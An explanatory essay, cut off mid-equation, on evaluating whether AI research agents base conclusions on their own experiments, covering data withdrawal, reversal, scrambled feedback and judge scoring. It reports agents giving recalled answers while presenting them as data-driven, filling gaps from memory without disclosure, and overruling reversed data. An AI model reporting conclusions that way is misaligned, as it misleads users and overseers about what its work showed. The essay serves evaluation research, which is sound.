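# Testing whether an AI research agent's conclusions depend on its own experiments

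## What it means for a conclusion to depend on an experiment

A research agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a study, runs code or orders measurements, reads the results and reports a conclusion. The model learned much of the published literature during training, so it usually starts with an expectation about the answer, called its prior. If the experiment agrees with the prior, the report alone doesn't show whether the agent relied on the results or would have reached the same conclusion without them. A conclusion has evidence dependence if different results would have changed it in the right way. Evaluators test for this mostly by altering the data without telling the agent and checking whether the conclusion changes to match.

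People commission experiments to learn something they do not already know. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well agents judge which experiments are worth running, notes that a cheap test is useful only if its outcome is not obvious beforehand. An agent that returns its prior after ten expensive training runs has wasted them. It also misleads readers, who take its report as new evidence for published findings when it only repeats them.

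### Inside the loop

Engineers call the software around the model the scaffold. As Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, describe it, the scaffold formats a prompt, passes the model's tool calls to the computer, appends whatever comes back to the conversation, and repeats until some stopping condition holds. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, put the same loop in symbols. The agent receives a task *x* and can work on data *E*. At step *i* it takes an action *uᵢ*, say a piece of code, and running that code on the data returns an observation *oᵢ*. After *n* steps the agent gives an answer *a*:

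τ = (u₁, o₁, …, uₙ, oₙ),  oᵢ = Exec(uᵢ, E),  a = π_θ(x, τ)

Here τ is the trace, the record of what the agent did and saw, and π_θ is the agent, with trained parameters θ. The data affect the answer only through the observations. Everything the model learned in training is in θ, and the agent's actions also depend on θ, so this prior affects both what the agent measures and how it interprets the measurements.

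Suppose a user asks an agent whether a common training technique improves the accuracy of an image classifier. The agent trains ten pairs of models, where the models in each pair share a random seed and differ only in whether they use the technique. The ten differences in accuracy average +0.6 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.8, which gives a 95% interval from just above zero to about 1.2. The agent reports that the technique improves accuracy modestly. Most papers on the technique also report a modest improvement.

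That agreement is less of a coincidence than it looks, because published papers usually answer this kind of question with "yes, it helps." *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 articles that applied machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. In that review, 93% of the articles claimed to beat traditional methods, and 79% of those claims rested on weak baselines. The paper also cites psychology, where 96% of standard papers reported positive results, against 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) calls the difference between the published success rate and the real one the "null result gap." Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that a model trained on this record takes the consensus of the field as its prior.

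The prior is also accurate enough to be mistaken for a finding. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five frontier models to forecast the effect of 269 changes to machine-learning code before seeing any outcome. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time and the weakest 69%, although about half of the changes came from prompts asking for a worse score. The models were less accurate about the size of the effect. Even for the best model, the outcomes explained only half the variance in the forecasts, and all five models underestimated large changes. One would expect such a forecaster to say something like "Yes, modestly." The models saw the code and its current score, so they were forecasting results for a particular program and probably drew on more than remembered papers.

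Agents do not always report what they expected. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which the agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results.

### Three routes to "yes, modestly"

The agent may have *derived* the answer by computing the ten differences and concluding from them. It may have *recalled* the answer from training, without using the trials. Or it may have reached the answer by *elimination* of the other options.

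Elimination needs a closed list of options, which benchmarks often supply. In one question that Zhang and Li used, the agent has to pick which of four genes identifies endothelial cells in a tendon dataset. They deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left", since the other three are well-known markers of other cell types. It received full marks because the benchmark's answer key (the conclusion it counts as correct for the original data) had not changed. In the running example, an agent could also answer by elimination if the user offered only "improves accuracy slightly", "doubles accuracy" and "stops the model from learning". A quick look at one working run would rule out the last two, so the agent would never have to compare the pairs.

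An agent can combine these routes within a run, and on a familiar question they all lead to the same conclusion. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, gives the classic example of a model that looks at an orbit and returns an inverse-square law of gravity. The model may have inferred the law from the orbit, or it may have recognised the setting and recalled Newton's law.

### A counterfactual definition

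Whether the data made the difference is a question about what would have happened with other data. To answer it, the evaluator first needs to know which conclusion a given version of the data supports, and Zhang and Li settle that with a reference statistic, a calculation they fix in advance and write as *s\**(*E*). For the ten trials it could be the mean paired difference with its interval: "improves" if the interval lies above zero, "harms" if it lies below, undecided otherwise. An intervention is then a deliberate change to the evidence that leaves the task and the prompt alone. A conclusion depends on the evidence if

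- it stays the same under a null edit, such as shuffling rows, which leaves *s\** where it was;
- it changes, or the agent says that the data cannot decide, under a withdrawal, which removes the support for any answer;
- it moves to the newly supported answer under a reversal, which changes *s\** to a different, known conclusion.

The reference statistic defines what "in the right way" means. An agent that switches its conclusion to "harms" because somebody shuffled the rows is sensitive to its data but still fails.

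Language models also vary from run to run, so "would have been different" has to mean "would have been different much more often". David Lewis held that one event causally depends on another if it would not have happened without it. For chancy processes, he required only that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out both versions. An evaluator therefore needs to measure run-to-run agreement as a baseline, which is how often two runs on identical data reach the same conclusion. If two runs on unchanged data disagree one time in ten, then a conclusion that changes one time in ten after a reversal is not evidence that the agent relied on the experiment.

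Lewis's account has a well-known difficulty that also applies here. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second, seeing this, holds his fire. The first shot caused the death, yet the dictator would have died without it. An agent's recall of the literature can be a similar backup. The agent may honestly conclude "yes, modestly" from its ten trials when it would have given the same answer from the literature had the results been missing. Withdrawing the results then leaves the answer unchanged, even though the data produced it in the original run. Reversing the results separates the two sources better, because the agent would then answer "yes" from recall but "no" from the data. An unchanged answer after withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignored its data in the original run. It is much better evidence of another fault, filling gaps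 from memory, which the reader has no way to detect if the agent doesn't disclose it.

Epistemologists make a related distinction between having a good reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, a lawyer finds a valid argument that his client is innocent but believes it only because of his faith in tarot cards. Philosophers disagree about whether his belief is justified. An agent is in much the same position if its trace contains a flawless analysis but its answer comes from recall, and reading the analysis more closely will not show that the answer was recalled.

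### Why one run cannot settle it

Zhang and Li turn this into a short formal argument. For any trace and answer that an agent produces on the original data, there could be two agents that both produce them but respond differently when the data are reversed. One switches to the newly supported answer, and the other keeps the old one, so only the first agent's conclusion depends on the evidence. A grader who sees only the original run, with or without the answer key, receives identical inputs for both agents and must give them identical scores. In the running example, both agents train the twenty models, compute +0.6 and write "yes, modestly". If the labels "with" and "without" are swapped in the results, the first agent writes "no" and the second still writes "yes, modestly".

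The argument is slightly too broad in covering *any* trace. Suppose an agent launches the trials, never opens the file with the accuracies and reports "yes, modestly". Data can affect the answer only through the agent's observations, and none of these would change if the accuracies did. Two agents that match on the original data would then receive the same inputs on the reversed data and, apart from random variation, give the same answer, so the construction fails. A grader who reads that trace can tell from one run that the conclusion did not depend on the results. The proposition therefore needs an extra condition, that the intervention changes at least one observation. With that condition, a single run can sometimes refute dependence but can never establish it.

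Suppose the report gives the mean difference as 0.63 points and the results file agrees to the second decimal. It is conceivable that the agent would have printed 0.63 whatever the file contained, but very unlikely, so the trace is good evidence that the number came from the data. The trace is much weaker evidence that the agent's conclusion, "yes", depended on the data, because the agent might also have answered "yes" if the difference had been 0.05 or −0.2. How much weight a trace deserves is therefore an empirical question, and the answer can differ between two claims in the same report.

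Interventions do not fully remove this limitation. Two agents could agree when the data are original, withdrawn or reversed, yet differ on a fourth version that nobody tried. As with any other system, a finite set of tests supports a generalisation about how an agent treats evidence, and it is safer when the tested changes resemble the ones that matter in use.

### Where in the run the results can matter

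So far "the conclusion" has meant the last line of the agent's report. Results can also affect which experiment the agent runs next and how it interprets a result. An agent can respond to evidence at one of these points but not at another.

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) separately evaluates how agents choose what to measure and how they make their final choice. The agents search a simulated protein assay with 60 noisy measurements and then nominate one candidate. Exploration loss is the gap in true value between the best candidate available and the best one the agent tried, and selection loss is the gap between the best one it tried and the one it nominated. Three of the five models used 75% to 94% of their measurements to re-test old candidates. They chose almost perfectly among the few they had tried, but they had never measured better ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about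 as well as a simple scripted strategy but lost more in selection (0.38 against 0.23), often because it relied on a single lucky reading. These losses measure the quality of decisions rather than their dependence on evidence, but a test of the final pick alone would have attributed three of the models' failures to the wrong stage.

Agents can interpret the same result differently. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same survey data but opposing beliefs about whether immigration erodes support for the welfare state. Two agents got nearly identical negative estimates. The one with the anti-immigration belief took them as evidence of erosion, while the other attributed them to differences between countries and added controls. Often an agent has no visible step where it interprets its results. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) classified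 the steps of a planning-style agent and found that 83% were tests and none updated a belief.

An agent can base one conclusion on its evidence and then fail to do so for the next. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, had agents look for a way to tell two kinds of particle apart in a simulated light detector, and gave five of them background notes containing a false claim. All five rejected the claim based on the evidence. One of them then chose a different measure and defended it by citing a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although the spread in its own table was 6.73 nanoseconds.

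### Dependence is not soundness

A conclusion can depend on the data and still be bad science. If the agent in the running example compared its best run with the technique against its average run without it, its answer would change with the accuracies but would be biased every time. Miao and colleagues studied agents with a subtler bias. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models to real data and reported one, so every reported number came from the data. But the agents explored different models depending on the belief they had been given, and then tended to report a result that supported it. Agents given opposing beliefs still reached opposing conclusions after the researchers had randomly broken the link between immigration and welfare attitudes in the data. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports across the study's four questions.

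Conversely, an agent may be right to stick with a well-replicated finding when ten noisy trials contradict it, depending on the strength of the evidence on each side. Zhang and Li call responsiveness to evidence necessary for data-driven reasoning but insufficient for scientific quality. That seems right as long as "responsiveness" means that some possible result would have changed the agent's conclusion, not that every surprising result must change it.

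### The interventions

The change an evaluator should make depends on which of these things is in doubt. Zhang and Li edit existing data files. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) corrupted the results while the agent was still choosing experiments, and found that the agents they tested performed about as well with false feedback as with true feedback. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) found that newer models do worse without feedback, so whether feedback matters can depend on the model. Chauhan changes the exponent in the inverse-square law from 2 to 2.3. *SciGame* (2026) also pairs real scientific relations with altered ones behind the same interface, and adds a condition in which the agent gets no data and has only its prior. Other evaluators build the dataset themselves so that they know what is in it.

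| Intervention | In the running example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Null edit | Shuffle the order of the ten pairs | Does the conclusion hold still when nothing relevant has changed? |
| Withdrawal | Delete the accuracies of the models trained without the technique | Does the agent say that the data no longer decide? |
| Reversal | Swap the "with" and "without" labels, so that +0.6 becomes −0.6 | Does the conclusion move to what the data now support? |
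| Scrambled feedback | Return real accuracies attached to the wrong training runs | Does the agent use results when it picks the next experiment? |
| Altered laws | Simulate a world in which the technique lowers accuracy | Can the agent find an answer that recall would get wrong? |
| Planted effect | Add a gain of known size to the accuracies | Does the agent find an effect that is there, and get its size right? |
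| Null dataset | Generate accuracies that the technique does not affect | Does the agent report an effect that is not there? |

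## Removing and reversing the evidence in an agent's data

The simplest way to remove evidence is to ask an agent the question without giving it the data files. If it scores as well without the data as with them, the score is weak evidence of its ability to analyse data. Several benchmarks included this check before anyone edited individual files.

### Withholding or shuffling the whole dataset

*DiscoveryBench* (2024) gives agents datasets from published papers and asks for the finding that the data support. A GPT-4 grader scores each answer from 0 to 100. In one baseline, the model sees only the goal and a description of the dataset. Llama-3 scored 11.5 in this baseline, and three agents using Llama-3 scored between 11.5 and 13.5 with the actual data. GPT-4o scored about 15 with the data but 0.0 without them, because it refused to guess. A no-data score therefore depends on both what a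 model knows and how willing it is to guess.

A high no-data score need not come from memory either. *GenoMAS* (2025) reports a baseline that answered 20 DiscoveryBench tasks without any analysis. On nine of them it scored about 70, because the question already named the variables, and sometimes the direction of the effect, so the model could simply echo it. On the other eleven it scored about 1.5. (The contrast is partly built in, since *GenoMAS* sorted the tasks by whether this baseline could solve them.)

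In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three data-science benchmarks without their data files. Performance fell by 40.5% on QRData, by 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and by 86.8% on DAEval. They then dropped every task that at least three of five frontier models solved without the files. In *HeurekaBench*, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) discarded any multiple-choice question on single-cell biology that GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answered correctly without the data. Filters like these make a benchmark harder to pass from memory, but they will need repeating as models learn more. They also only remove whole questions, so when an agent gets a surviving question right, they don't show whether it analysed the data or glanced at them and ruled out the other options.

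*Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery* (Luo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduced BAISBench, the benchmark that Zhang and Li later edited, and tested it with a stronger control. The benchmark draws on 41 published single-cell studies, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells. GPT-4o turned the studies' conclusions into 193 multiple-choice questions, which a human expert revised. Without the datasets, agents still scored well above chance. Luo and colleagues attributed this to the prompt, which in the no-data condition no longer told agents to answer from the data provided. They restored the instruction and paired each question with an unrelated dataset. Scores fell substantially, and the agents often reported that they had too little information. They concluded that the instruction makes agents reason from the data and that the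 benchmark is valid.

The control does not fully support that conclusion. An agent that gets an unrelated dataset, such as lung cells for a question about tendons, can see the mismatch at once and decline to answer. It might behave quite differently if the data had the right tissue and cell types but lacked one gene. The shuffled control also gives only an average over the benchmark, so it can't identify which correct answers on the proper data came from those data.

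In *scBench-Long*, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a finer edit on one task, swapping the labels "singlet" and "tumor_cluster" in a melanoma dataset while leaving the gene expression and immune-receptor data alone. Many models relabelled the result to match the expected biology, or followed the data part of the way and then overgeneralised. The severity of these failures is hard to judge because the untouched measurements still belonged to the original cells, so a careful analyst might have noticed that the labels were wrong and switched them back. With a hand-made swap, the evaluator usually assumes which answer the edited data support instead of computing it.

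### The procedure

Zhang and Li compute the supported answer for every version of the data. Their procedure runs as follows.

1. Fix the reference statistic before building anything. If the question asks which cell type expresses a gene most strongly, the statistic is the gene's mean expression in each cell type. A single calculation of this kind could decide only 22 of the 193 BAISBench questions. In four of the 22 the original data did not support the benchmark's own answer key. For example, two cell types tied in one question, and in another a rival gene marked the cells more strongly than the "correct" one. That left 18 questions from 13 studies.
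2. Build three edited versions of each dataset. The null edit shuffles the order of cells and genes and renames the cell barcodes and donors. The withdrawal deletes the gene in question, removes the comparison group, or makes the candidate cell populations equally large. The reversal swaps the values of two genes, moves a gene's expression from one cell type to another, or removes cells from selected populations until a different option is correct.
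3. Confirm each edit by recomputing the statistic on every file. Single-cell files often hold the same measurements several times, as raw counts and in one or more processed forms. If the evaluator edits only the main table, the old evidence survives in the raw counts, and an agent that looks there is right to keep its answer.
4. Remove leaks. During development, one agent recovered a swap from a file name stored in the header of a compressed (gzip) file. The single-cell files also carried precomputed summaries for each gene, which would still have shown the original values. Zhang and Li therefore passed every file through one program that drops the summaries and writes uniform headers. The unedited originals went through it too, since otherwise a difference in format would have told the versions apart.
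5. Run the same agent afresh on each version with the same prompt. Each run starts in a new sandbox with no web access and no memory of other runs. The agent submits an answer, its confidence, a judgement of whether the data support an answer, and a short statement of its evidence.
6. Run the agent with no data, giving it only the question and the study background.

An automated audit of all 2,944 runs found no agent that had looked outside its sandbox or reached the benchmark's answers.

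Zhang and Li tested five models across three scaffolds. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's Codex CLI ran GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra. In these two scaffolds, each model attempted every version three times. Biomni, a biomedical agent that used Sonnet 5, attempted each version once. Zhang and Li also added four problems from GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark of synthetic genetics datasets with known true values. They chose problems where the effect of an edit on the true value is known exactly. For example, swapping the patient and control samples should turn a difference of 2.40 into −2.40.

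### Evidence-grounded accuracy, worked on one question

Ordinary accuracy needs one run per question. Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) needs three: one on the original data *E*, one on the withdrawn version *E*ᵥᵥ and one on the reversed version *E*ᵣ. Write *a*(·) for the agent's answer on a given version, *c*\* for the answer key and *c*′ for the answer that the reversed data support. The agent can also raise a flag, meaning that it explicitly reports that the data do not support an answer. Then

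EGA = Pr[ *a*(*E*) = *c*\* and ( *a*(*E*ᵥᵥ) ≠ *a*(*E*) or flag(*E*ᵥᵥ) ) and *a*(*E*ᵣ) = *c*′ ]

The formula counts a correct answer only if the agent also reacts when the evidence is removed and switches to the right alternative when the evidence is reversed. A stricter variant accepts only the flag as a reaction to removal. The formula leaves out null edits, and Zhang and Li report the response to them separately.

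For example, the tendon question from the previous section asks which gene marks endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The reference statistic is each gene's mean expression in endothelial cells minus its mean in all other cells. PECAM1 has the largest difference in the original data, so the data support the answer key. The withdrawal deletes PECAM1 from every table. The reversal swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so PAX7 then has the largest difference.

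All 16 runs chose PECAM1 on the original data and again after the null edit. They came apart on the other two versions:

| Agent | Runs | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Counts towards EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 3 | PECAM1, with a flag | PAX7 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 2 | PECAM1, no flag | PAX7 | No |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1 | PECAM1, no flag | PECAM1 | No |
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Sol | 9 | PECAM1, no flag | PECAM1 | No |
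| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 1 | PECAM1, no flag | PECAM1 | No |

Accuracy on this question is 16 out of 16, and EGA is 3 out of 16. Haiku still named PECAM1 after the deletion, but its runs get credit because it had to pick an answer and had flagged that the data could not determine one.

The two GPT-5.6-Terra runs in the second row are harder to interpret. They followed the swap, so they were reading the expression values, but they lost credit because they named the deleted gene without flagging the gap. Zhang and Li classify this pattern as elimination. As with recall, the agent may have used elimination only as a backup when data were missing. EGA therefore also penalises agents that fill a gap without disclosing it. How often agents follow the reversal is a better measure of whether they use their data.

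### What the agents did

The three Claude models running in Claude Code averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without. Their EGA was 41%. Most of the 83% came from knowledge of the question, since also removing the study background only lowered accuracy to 78%.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Flags withdrawn evidence | Follows reversal | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
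| Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% | 31% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not run | 28% | 67% | 39% |

Chance explains very little of this. Two runs of a Claude agent on identical data agreed 98% of the time, and so did a run on the original data and one on the null edit. Shuffling and renaming therefore changed the answers no more than a rerun did.

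After a reversal, 61% of the Claude runs moved to the newly supported answer and 30% kept the old one. The rest chose a third option or gave no answer. After a withdrawal, the runs still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. Only 35% stated that the data could not determine the answer, and 84% of those runs still gave the original answer. The agents had usually noticed that something was missing. Their median running time rose from 30 to 49 seconds, and their mean confidence fell from 90 to 69 out of 100.

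The multiple-choice format explains part of this, because an agent can't answer "I can't tell" and can answer by elimination. Elimination is reasonable if one option must be correct, so the 77% overstates how often answers came from memory.

Having the data raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, yet 41% of runs met the EGA conditions. These figures are compatible because a no-data baseline measures how much of a benchmark an agent could solve from recall, and the agent may still use the data for those same questions when it has them.

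Results varied widely between questions. On six of the 18, every Claude run kept full credit after the withdrawal. On two, no run followed the reversal. One of those two allows a second defensible analysis, because several columns in the file record disease activity in different ways. Excluding the two questions with this kind of ambiguity raises the share of runs that follow a reversal from 61% to 65%. Runs followed 81% of reversals about which cell type expresses a gene, but 17% of reversals about which gene changes in a disease, a type that included only two questions.

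With only 18 questions, the 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 follows a reversal is wide, from 39% to 80%. The questions were also limited to those that one calculation could settle. The answer to six of them is a marker gene, and the Claude models answered 96% of those without any data. Questions that need more steps of analysis may be harder to answer from recall and easier to get wrong, so the 41% figure shouldn't be applied to the other 175 questions.

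### Why the least accurate model came out on top

Haiku 4.5 gave the fewest correct answers and had the highest EGA, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly and had the lowest. One plausible reason is that Haiku has learned less about marker genes, so its answers depend more on the numbers in the file. Haiku had the lowest accuracy without data and showed the recall pattern (keeping the key through both the withdrawal and the reversal) least often. Sonnet had the highest accuracy without data and showed that pattern most often.

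Another reason is how EGA is calculated. It counts any change of answer as a reaction to withdrawal, even a switch to a wrong option without mentioning the missing evidence. Haiku did this more than the others. After a withdrawal, its runs kept only 56% of the benchmark's credit, compared with 85% for Opus and 89% for Sonnet, although it flagged the problem no more often than Sonnet did. Such a switch does show that the answer depended on the deleted evidence, but that doesn't help a user who receives a confident wrong answer.

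The strict variant removes this advantage by requiring a flag, and all six agents then fall to between 17% and 28%. The more accurate agents still tend to score lower, but the differences are small. Even under the plain formula, the inverse relation between accuracy and EGA across the six agents is not statistically significant. The data are too limited to show that more accurate agents depend less on evidence, so the safer conclusion is that accuracy on these questions doesn't predict evidence dependence.

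### Hiding the gene names

An agent might keep its answer after a reversal because its prior overrides the data, or because it can't analyse the data well enough to see what changed. Zhang and Li separated these explanations by removing the prior while keeping the evidence. For ten questions that name genes, they replaced every gene symbol with an arbitrary identifier, such as G21386, consistently across the data, question, answer options and background. They also dropped the columns an agent could have used to translate the identifiers back. The reference statistic still supported the same option on all ten questions.

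| Claude models, ten gene questions | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Accuracy with original data | 94% | 91% |
| Follows reversal | 58% | 93% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |
| Benchmark credit after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |

With the gene names hidden, the agents dropped to near chance without data but did about as well as before with it, so they could do the analysis without knowing what the genes were. They also followed almost every reversal. The two GPT models changed in the same way, from following 53% of reversals each to 93% and 87%. Hiding the names changed neither the calculation nor the expression values, so this improvement suggests that weak analysis did not cause the earlier failures.

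Some of the traces fit this explanation closely. In one reversal, Zhang and Li moved the expression of RHO from rods to cones, the two kinds of light-sensing cell in the retina. RHO is the textbook marker of rods. Sonnet correctly measured its expression at about 55 in cones and 0.8 in rods, but relied on its prior when interpreting the result. It decided that the column was mislabelled and answered "rods" based on what it called "known biology".

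The result has other possible explanations, though. A gene's name gives an agent a prior about the answer, but it also lets the agent notice that a result is odd. With the names hidden, the reversed data look like any other dataset, so the agent has no reason to distrust them. The rise to 93% could therefore include agents that had deliberately overruled data they thought faulty, as Sonnet did with RHO, as well as agents that had ignored the data. An agent that sees arbitrary identifiers may also infer that its knowledge won't help, and so work more carefully. Zhang and Li say that anonymisation removes semantic cues, and that the result supports competition from the prior but doesn't prove that nothing else contributes.

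One of their own checks suggests that the prior does not compete with the data. If it did, we would expect agents to follow the reversal less often on questions they already know. Across runs, they followed it 62% of the time when they had answered the question correctly without data, and 57% of the time when they had not. However, this check compares different questions, and the ones that agents can't answer from memory may also be harder to analyse. The name-hiding experiment compares each question with itself, so I give its result more weight.

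Models can also give up a prior too easily. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) varied how much the prompt revealed about what the model was working on and tracked how its beliefs changed as results came in. The models overreacted to new data. Their beliefs shifted most at the first step, which seemed to overwrite most of the prior. Two differences from a multiple-choice question could matter here. Results arrive one after another, and the model has no list of options that includes a familiar answer.

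The synthetic genetics problems leave the agents little to recall. On the original data, Opus passed the official grader in 42% of runs, Sonnet in 17% and Haiku in none. When the data were reversed, the Claude models' answers still changed in the same way as the correct answer 53% of the time. This is about the highest rate to expect, since two runs on identical data agreed only 47% of the time. On these problems, the agents seem to be limited by unstable, imprecise analysis, with no sign that prior beliefs competed with the data.

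Two of the withdrawals in this set are open to question. Zhang and Li shuffled the genotypes between donors in one problem and the measured traits between lines in another, which destroyed the link the agent was supposed to estimate. The agents never flagged this and instead fitted a model and reported an effect near zero. But shuffled data do support an estimate near zero, so the agents arguably read them correctly.

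### How graders scored the same runs

The same runs can also test the graders. Zhang and Li gave each grader the original answer key, as in ordinary use, and did not reveal that the data had changed. They then took pairs of runs on reversed data, one that followed the reversal and one that did not, and measured how often the grader gave the higher score to the run that followed the reversal, counting ties as half. This rate should be near 1 for a grader that rewards attention to evidence and 0.5 for one that is indifferent to it.

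The benchmark's own score came out at 0.11. This follows almost directly from comparing answers with a fixed key, because an agent that follows reversed data away from the key must lose. In normal use nobody reverses the data, and agents don't lose for reading them. The result shows that the score measures whether an answer agrees with the key, not how the agent reached it.

Language-model judges had a better chance of noticing that the results supported a different answer, because they saw the question, the key, the final answer and a condensed trace with the agent's code and outputs. Claude Opus 5.5 as judge still came out at 0.12, and GPT-5.6-Sol at 0.10. Both judges were making the same mistake, and their scores correlated at 0.91, the kind of agreement that evaluators often take as a sign of reliability.

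In one test, Zhang and Li removed every cell from patients with deep tooth decay but kept the question of which gene becomes more active in that condition. Opus, GPT-5.6-Sol and Biomni each reported that the samples were missing, then answered VCAM1 based on the gene's known function. The benchmark gave all three runs full marks, and the Opus judge gave each 7 out of 10.

The agents' own reports were better than either kind of grader at showing whether a run had followed the reversed data. Among Claude runs that followed a reversal, 84% reported that the data fully supported their answer, compared with 13% of those that kept the old answer. An evaluator could treat a report of less than full support as a simple warning sign, at least until someone trains agents to score well on this measure.

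### Three repairs, and a change to the agent

Zhang and Li added an answer option, "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer." On the original data, no agent chose it, and accuracy was 97%. After a withdrawal, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs, and credit for the original key fell from 77% to 31%. In one case, Sonnet had found that the gene TMPRSS2 was missing and answered from memory, but it abstained when given the new option. A good part of the earlier failure therefore came from the answer format. The option made less difference for reversals, where credit for the original key fell only from 30% to 21%. In those cases the data do support an answer, so abstaining would be wrong. The option also helped little on marker-gene questions, which agents kept answering by elimination.

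The judges handled reversals better when their prompt stated that matching the key was not sufficient and required a low score for any answer that the agent's own analysis did not support. With the new prompt, the Opus judge's figure over all the Claude runs rose from 0.11 to 0.82, and its scores were no less stable under null edits. The scores for the three VCAM1 runs dropped from 7 to 3. The GPT judge improved to 0.73 on a smaller set of runs. But both judges still gave some credit to answers whose evidence had been removed, and Zhang and Li had no human graders to check them against. The new prompt also cannot help a judge spot a recalled answer that comes with a sound analysis.

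For the synthetic problems, a check on whether the answer moves correctly between versions replaced the pass mark. On the problem with patient and control samples, Opus estimated a difference of 1.87 on the original data and −1.87 after the swap. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40. The official grader failed both answers for being too far off, the same score it would give an agent that never noticed the swap. The new check gives credit for the change of sign, but it doesn't measure accuracy, and it works only on problems where the evaluator knows exactly how the true answer should change. It also fails agents whose estimates vary too much on the same data. In another problem, GPT-5.6-Sol always picked the right gene location after a swap, but its estimate of the strength of selection ranged from 0.04 to 0.10 on identical data, so its answers never matched closely enough.

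All of these repairs alter the question or the scoring. Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026), in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, instead build the safeguard into the agent. Their system, DiscoPER, looks for patterns in wildlife observations. It writes each hypothesis with code to test it, and accepts the hypothesis only if the effect is large enough and statistically significant in both the data it worked on and a held-out portion that it can use only once.

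To see whether the system was reciting textbook ecology, researchers reversed five well-known patterns in the data table. For example, they moved 70% of the fungus records into spring, although fungi mostly fruit in autumn. The language model kept proposing hypotheses from its own knowledge, and these made up a growing share of the total as the run went on. The statistical test rejected those that the altered data did not support, and the remaining discoveries followed the altered patterns.

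This suggests that a model's strong prior does less harm when the model only proposes conclusions and a fixed test decides which ones to keep. In Zhang and Li's setup, the model both proposed and chose the conclusions, so Sonnet could measure RHO correctly and still answer "rods". But a fixed test can only reject conclusions that the model proposes. If the model never proposes that fungi peak in spring, the reversed pattern in the data goes unnoticed.

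## Scrambling the results an agent receives while it experiments

Editing a data file tests how an agent interprets existing results. Many research agents also decide which results to collect, using the outcomes of one batch of experiments to choose the next. Such an agent could choose every batch from its prior, ignoring the outcomes, and its search would still look sensible because each batch would contain plausible candidates. To test whether the outcomes guide the search, an evaluator can return real outcomes attached to the wrong experiments and compare the agent's performance with a search on true feedback.

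Most of these tests use gene screens, in which biologists switch off single genes (or increase their activity) and measure how the cells respond. A gene with a large enough effect counts as a hit. Published screens often cover nearly every human gene, so an evaluator can look up the outcome of almost any experiment the agent orders.

### A five-gene example

Suppose the agent's first batch contains three genes from family A and two from family B, and an effect above 1.0 counts as a hit.

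| Gene | True feedback | Scrambled feedback | Omitted feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.1, hit | 0.2, miss | tested |
| A2 | 1.6, hit | 2.1, hit | tested |
| A3 | 0.4, miss | 0.1, miss | tested |
| B1 | 0.2, miss | 1.6, hit | tested |
| B2 | 0.1, miss | 0.4, miss | tested |

Scrambling breaks the link between gene and outcome but keeps the same five values, so their average is still 0.88 and there are still two hits. The prompt also keeps its length and format. An agent given the true results would test more of family A, where two of three genes were hits, but the scrambled results make family B look slightly better. The evaluator always scores the search by the true outcomes, so an agent that follows the scrambled results wastes experiments on family B, while an agent that works from its prior does equally well whether the results are true or scrambled.

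A2 is still labeled a hit after scrambling, but only by coincidence. In a batch of *n* genes with *h* hits, a true hit keeps its label with probability *h*/*n*, which is 40% here and 8% in a batch of 100 with eight hits. In the larger batch, about 85 of the 100 labels stay the same because most genes are misses. The labels still carry no information, since a gene marked "hit" is no more likely to be a true hit than a gene marked "miss".

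If the evaluator shuffles outcomes only within each round, the number of hits per round stays correct. An agent that tests family A in one round and family B in the next can then learn from the totals which family is better. Scrambling within rounds may therefore understate how much an agent relies on its results.

Omission is gentler. The agent sees which genes it has tested but not what happened, so it knows that it has no results and nothing misleads it. Write *T*, *S* and *N* for the number of hits found with true, scrambled and no feedback. Then

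*T* − *S* = (*T* − *N*) + (*N* − *S*)

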